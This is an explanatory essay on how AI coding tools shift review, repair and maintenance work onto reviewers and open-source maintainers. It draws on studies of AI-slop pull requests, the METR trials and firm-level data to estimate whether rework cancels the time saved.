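Authors get credit when their pull requests merge, while reviewers, maintainers and whoever is on call deal with the mistakes. This was true before AI, but writing a plausible change used to take enough time and knowledge to limit how many one person could submit.

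Suppose a developer needs four hours to write and test a change, and a colleague needs half an hour to review it. With an AI tool, the developer can produce the change in half an hour without reading it, but the colleague now needs an hour and a half. The developer saves three and a half hours, and the reviewer spends an extra hour. If the developer uses the saved time to submit seven more changes, the reviewer faces 12 hours of work for every four hours the developer spends. The developer's output looks eight times as high, with no change in the reviewer's.

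Companies can make this worse through what they measure. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed said performance reviews may put more weight on numbers, such as merging three pull requests a week. Another said managers expect AI to finish tasks quickly and don't include review time in their estimates. The typical survey respondent already spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Of the respondents, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI, and 13% felt it less often. Reviewers under that pressure may approve code they have not properly read, which passes the work on again, to whoever maintains the code.

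A target for the share of code that AI writes would also reward teams for generating code twice and penalise them for careful editing. Suppose an AI tool writes 100 lines and a reviewer has it rewrite 60 of them. The tool has now written 160 lines, so the rework raises its share. If a person corrects the 60 lines by hand, the share falls. Xu and colleagues cite a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and a forecast by Microsoft's chief technology officer that the share across the industry will reach 95% by 2030. Neither figure is a target, but a manager could easily make it one. None of these studies measured how much rework such targets cause.

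Open-source contributors have other reasons to submit code they haven't checked. In online discussions analysed in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), people attributed this to cash rewards for finding bugs and the wish for a busy GitHub profile to show employers. One wrote that "there's incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes". Maintainers have to spend time on these submissions, and the contributors bear none of that burden.

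Reviewers don't seem to object to AI code as such. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026, not the team that studied code survival) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence of testing, if the author answered questions and would maintain the code. When these conditions aren't met, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change and test it. The researchers call the missing work "reviewability debt".

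Prominent programmers disagree about how much of this work should fall to the person submitting the code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects their public statements. Simon Willison, who writes widely about AI coding, describes junior engineers who hand colleagues huge, untested pull requests and expect reviewers to handle the rest. He thinks engineers should prove that their code works. Another developer in the collection admits they don't read most of the code their agents write. That may be reasonable on a personal project, where the developer also has to deal with any mistakes, but it is harder to defend when somebody else maintains the code.

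### The burden on open-source maintainers

Open-source maintainers are the most exposed, because anyone can send them a pull request and many of them are volunteers. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May 2026, and stayed above 320 through July.

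Two projects received 42% of the flagged pull requests. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for building command-line tools, had 291. The typical affected project had only four or five. Most contributors sent just one, so blocking repeat senders would not have stopped many of them. The flagged pull requests typically added only 33 lines, and maintainers rarely merged them. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in 14% of cases.

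The true number is certainly higher, because the search found only pull requests with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label, and missed bad submissions that maintainers closed without comment. Because the search relied on this wording, part of the growth may come from more projects adopting the label. Some maintainers gave only an impression as their reason, such as that the code looked like AI, so a few careful contributors may be among the 1,786.

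Afroz and colleagues tried to measure the effect across open source more broadly. They used 2023 and 2024 activity in 294 widely used projects to predict activity in 2025, then compared the prediction with what happened. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected, or about 520 more a week in total. The share that maintainers merged hardly changed overall, but for people who contributed only once it was 18.18% lower than expected, a drop of about 9 percentage points from an expected rate of roughly one half.

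These averages don't support the paper's comparison with a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a computer. Of the 520 extra pull requests a week, only about 25 came from one-time contributors, or one more per project every 12 weeks. Allowing for the lower merge rate, one-time contributors sent roughly 50 more unsuccessful pull requests a week across all 294 projects. The study also counts every departure from the prediction as an effect of AI, though ordinary growth could account for some of it. But a few projects can be overwhelmed while the average hardly changes, as the figures for transformers and click suggest. The data also stop in December 2025, before most of the growth that Raskin and colleagues found.

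The clearest case of a project changing its rules is curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. In January 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports, curl ended the bug bounty it had run for six years, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Afroz and colleagues, drawing on published accounts, say the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, so volunteers had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. Reviewing these reports wasn't strictly rework, since they weren't code, but the incentive was the same as with AI-generated code. A reporter could generate a claim in minutes and might win money, while curl's maintainers had to investigate it.

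Other projects have restricted outside code directly. According to *We Permit the Use of AI*, Apache Flink, a data-processing system, closes AI-generated pull requests without review if the author doesn't appear to have refined them. Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, asks people to get approval before sending large changes. Kilo Code limits each contributor to three pull requests at a time. PocketBase, a small database server, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a code-hosting site, has banned contributions generated by language models, and that GitHub has announced new ways for projects to limit outside contributions.

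### Returning the work to authors

Most of these rules are meant to make authors check their code before anybody else sees it. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a framework based on open-source AI policies, calls this "no burden shifting", meaning that contributors who use AI must not leave maintainers with an unreasonable amount of checking, debugging or long-term upkeep. The Linux kernel project applies a version of this by requiring a person to take legal responsibility for AI-assisted contributions. The Ghostty terminal project requires contributors to understand the code they submit and penalises low-effort AI work.

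Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about possible remedies, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The table shows eight of the 11. The middle column is inferred from the paper's descriptions.

| Remedy | Who does the extra work | Likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks before review | Author | 73% |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs unread | Author | 71% |
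| Asking contributors to show that they understand their change | Author and maintainer | 67% |
| Requiring authors to disclose AI use | Author | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before the code | Author and maintainer | 62% |
| Letting an AI tool review first | Software | 48% |
| Verifying identity or requiring a trusted member's endorsement | Author and trusted members | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of submissions among more people | Community | 34% |

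Respondents preferred remedies that require little from maintainers. The least popular remedy would require more from the community, although it might also train new maintainers. These figures measure which remedies people would accept, not whether the remedies work.

Evidence that any of this reduces cleanup is thin. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that linked explicit AI policies to more disclosure and more discussion during review, but projects that write a policy may simply be better organised. More discussion could also mean more work for the reviewer, at least until authors learn what the project expects. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors run an AI review before submitting, but this also rests on developers' opinions.

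Giving the extra work to an AI reviewer may encourage contributors to check their own code even less. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. The tool reduced the load on maintainers, and contributors sent more pull requests for the first few months. Contributions then fell below the level in comparison projects, and a larger share of pull requests failed. Contributors also handed more of their submissions to agents, perhaps because they took the AI reviewer as a sign that the project welcomed automated work.

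Rules that keep out careless contributors can also keep out good ones. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* warns that limits and approval steps make contributing harder for people who would have sent useful work. Maintainers need some of those people because newcomers are the most likely source of future reviewers. In Afroz and colleagues' mailing-list sample, one mentor said their project had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers. This saves current maintainers time, but if many projects do the same, fewer people will learn the code well enough to share the cleanup later.

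## Does the rework cancel the time saved?

Rework probably uses up some, but not all, of the time that AI tools save. Nobody has timed the writing, review, repair and upkeep of the same code, so any total has to combine figures from different sources. Timed trials of developers cover little beyond writing the code. Studies of whole companies cover everything up to the finished product, but rework is only one reason why the number of finished products grows more slowly than the amount of code.

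### The sum for one change

For a single change, the sum is

net time saved = writing time saved − extra review − extra repair − extra later maintenance

"Extra" means compared with a person writing the same change by hand.

Suppose that reviewing a human-written change takes one hour and that repairing a faulty change after the merge takes eight. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes after 2.34% of human merges and 3.68% of agent merges. The difference costs

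0.0134 × 8 hours ≈ 0.11 hours, or about 6 minutes per change

AI changes at Google drew 1.39 times as many comments. If review time rises in proportion, a 60-minute review takes about 23 minutes longer (0.39 × 60). The total extra work is about 30 minutes. On a job that takes four hours by hand, a tool that cuts writing time by 20% saves 48 minutes, so the team gains about 18 minutes. If the tool cuts writing time by only 10%, it saves 24 minutes and the team loses about 6.

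The total moves a good deal when one input changes.

| Assumption | Extra review | Extra repair | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 23 min | 6 min | 30 min |
| Comments rise by only 9%, as they did for changes of equal size at one company | 5 min | 6 min | 12 min |
| AIDev lacks half of the human fixes, which narrows the gap in fix rates to 0.3 points | 23 min | 1 min | 25 min |
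| Each fix takes 40 hours | 23 min | 32 min | 56 min |

In the main example, review takes more time than repair because every change gets a review and few need a fix. Repair can take more time if the failures are slow to fix.

The one hour and the eight hours are guesses, and the other inputs come from very different settings. The fix rates describe open-source pull requests from the first half of 2025, and the comment ratio describes C++ at Google over the following year. The AI changes at Google were much longer than the human ones, so one AI change may have done the work of two human changes. Reviewing the same amount of work could then take less time than the example assumes.

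The example leaves out lasting flaws. If the extra complexity in the Cursor study slowed all later work by 6%, which is roughly what its model implies for lines of code, a full-time programmer would lose nearly half an hour a day. That loss would apply to every change in the codebase, including handwritten ones, so it could easily exceed the time spent on review and repair. It is also the least certain figure here, because the Cursor study did not time anyone's work.

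### Trials that timed developers

Randomised trials give the best estimates of the time AI saves in writing code, because developers don't choose for themselves whether to use it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three company trials of an assistant that completes code as the developer types. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave the assistant to a random subset of their developers. Among the 4,867 participants, those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The number of completed tasks reflects the time developers spend correcting their own code before they finish a task, but not the time a colleague spends fixing it a month later.

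A smaller trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found the opposite (METR, 2026). In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Prompting the AI, waiting for it, and checking and correcting its work seem to have taken longer than the typing it replaced. The result is sound for those developers and tools, but the tools are now nearly two years old.

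METR then ran a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in an estimated 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so both include the possibility of no effect.

METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did, 30 to 50% reported holding back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

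For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the other six. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand, the measured saving is 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all four, it is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment. It assigns them deliberately high speedups and gives them the same weight as the observed ones, which produces an overall speedup of about 20%. This is a generous scenario, not the analyst's best guess. The real figure could be higher still if many of the tasks that developers now hand to agents are ones they would never have agreed to do by hand.

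METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now run several agents at once, so it is hard to measure how long each task took. Someone who runs three agents from nine to eleven and finishes three tasks has worked for two hours, but could log two hours for each task. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found in OpenAI's usage data that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

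From talking to participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are weak evidence for the size of the increase. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but METR's first trial had shown that developers' own estimates of their speed can be well off.

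Even a precise result from this kind of trial would not show the team's net time savings, because METR timed the developer and not the reviewer or whoever fixes the code later. If the 18% saving is right, the developer saves about 22 minutes on a two-hour task, which is less than the 30 minutes of extra review and repair in the example above. On a four-hour task the developer saves 43 minutes, so the team saves time overall. Smaller changes also take less time to review, so the real difference between short and long tasks is probably less pronounced.

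### From commits to releases

Another approach is to measure how much more software people finish instead of counting hours. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using sources including Microsoft's internal records to find when each first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, to limit hidden AI use in the comparison group.

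The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. This table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

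A 180% rise in commits comes with a 30% rise in releases. Releases also rise less than commits with autocomplete alone, which raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports larger rises of 240% in commits and 80% in projects, but the same 30% rise in releases. These figures presumably come from a revised version of the paper with more than 500,000 developers.

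Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. People have to assemble lines into a working change, review it, and decide when the product is ready. How much a gain in code raises the output of later stages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so a company that buys more buses without hiring drivers runs no more services. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The paper's estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

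In the model, if the supply from the previous stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity, so σ = 0.25 gives ρ = −3. θ is how strongly output responds to a small increase in the supply of code. If we assume θ = 0.5, 1% more code yields 0.5% more output. Doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by about 26%. More code than that adds almost nothing, because the people at that stage have become the limit. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and ten times as much would more than triple it.

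The human effort in the paper's model includes review, coordination and design decisions as well as rework, so the gap between 180% and 30% doesn't show what share of AI code people had to redo. Even if AI wrote flawless code, somebody would still have to decide what to build and when to release it, and the gain would still shrink. The model does have a term for how much AI output a person can review in an hour, which more faults would lower, but the published elasticity doesn't separate the effect of faults from that of everything else that takes people's time.

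Demirer and colleagues chose the 0.25 to match the shrinkage they had seen, so it is also not independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. Anything else that causes shrinkage affects the number too. For example, agents may save their work in smaller, more frequent commits, and people may use agents for experiments they never meant to release. Many projects release on a schedule, such as once a month, and put more into each release when they have more code.

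Release counts can also overstate output, because a team that ships a broken version and then a repaired one has made two releases. Some of the 30% could be rework, but the paper doesn't separate repairs from new features.

With those reservations, the 30% gain is moderately favorable to AI tools. Developers review and correct code before a release, so if they worked the same hours as before, the gain already accounts for the time spent on that part of the rework. But the researchers had no data on hours and could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The number of new apps rose by varying amounts in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

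### Finished work inside companies

GitHub releases provide little information about the private software that most programmers are paid to write. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this software in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using Jellyfish's records of coding, task tracking and meetings. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. They measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. An issue counts as resolved once the code for it is in use.

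In the August 2026 version, which covered 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% but produced no significant rise in resolved issues, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Bigger issues could have hidden a real gain, so the researchers predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found that the average hadn't changed.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, and the new results are somewhat more favourable to AI. Woodruff (2026) summarises them from a developer's point of view in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

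| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (time to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the limit set in the August version. The data now include five more months, with newer agents, and a different set of firms, and either change could explain the difference. The earlier conclusion that agents produce more code but no more finished work is therefore out of date, though the new result is borderline and could change again.

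The August version also has the most direct sign of rework. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose 12 percentage points, from 13% to about 25%. Firms were also opening 23% more pull requests, so reviewers who once sent back 13 out of 100 would now send back about 31 out of 123, or 2.4 times as many.

The pull requests had not become significantly larger, so size can't be the reason here, although it explains much of Google's gap in review comments. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents hand over less finished drafts. That is plausible, but reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said their company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Under a rule like that, reviewers could request more changes and take longer even if the code had not got worse. This is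 one account from 21 interviews, so we don't know how many of the firms did the same.

The rise in review time overstates the rise in review work. According to Woodruff, changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review takes 58.5% longer. If reviewers spent 58.5% more effort on each of 35.7% more pull requests, their total work would more than double (1.585 × 1.357 ≈ 2.15), but Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%. "Active review" probably includes hours when the reviewer was waiting for the author or doing something else.

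They also estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7%. If both percentages refer to hours, a team saves time overall if it had been spending less than about 52% as long on reviewing as on coding (0.227 ÷ 0.434). A developer who used to code for 20 hours a week and review for 6 would save about 4.5 hours of coding and spend about 2.6 more on reviewing. Someone who reviewed for eight hours a week, in the middle of the range that Newman and colleagues found typical, would save time overall only if they had been coding for more than about 15 hours. Most developers probably save time on these figures, but the senior engineers who do most of the reviewing may not.

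Each resolved issue also takes more pull requests than before, about 19% more on the November figures (1.357 ÷ 1.137). Some of the extra pull requests may be follow-up repairs, but agents may also be splitting tasks into more pieces, or developers may be doing small jobs that nobody entered in Jira. Reported bugs per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching faults before release, but notes that the paper has no data on outages and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

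### Other places the saved time can go

If a firm writes 44% more code but finishes only 13.7% more work, rework doesn't necessarily explain the gap. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of the study, lists several other uses for the saved time, such as more testing, more careful review and reducing old technical debt. It also notes that many companies assign AI to low-risk maintenance before they trust it with important features. Jellyfish has a commercial reason to prefer these explanations, but none of them is far-fetched.

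Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers in 103 open-source AIDev projects before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers in projects without agents as a control. Coding effort stayed about the same. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and testing improved slightly on all three of the study's measures. A count of finished features would miss time spent on tests and explanations, though AI tools may have written much of both.

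Awan's findings on review contradict the company data. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in control projects, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Companies that pay reviewers and are responsible for outages may have responded to the same increase in code by reviewing it more carefully, while volunteers had less reason to.

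### Saving time by reviewing less

Chen and Stratton's model projects that if review stays slow, software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 and level off, according to Woodruff. If review sped up as much as coding, output would rise by 341.4%. Five-year projections from a model like this are very uncertain, but the gap between these two gives companies a strong reason to cut review time.

Merging AI changes unread is a gamble because the time saved depends on how often those changes fail and how long the failures take to deal with. At 1.39 hours per review, skipping the review saves about 83 minutes per change. If each fix takes eight hours, the fix rate would have to rise by about 17 percentage points, from 3.68% to roughly 21%, to cancel that saving. If the average failure takes 80 hours, because a few are outages or security breaches, a rise of 1.7 points is enough. Few teams know either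 how many hours their average failure takes or how many faults their reviewers prevent.

Woodruff worries that managers won't be able to tell whether review has become easier or reviewers have stopped reading the code, because time to approval falls in either case and the faults reviewers miss may take months to appear.
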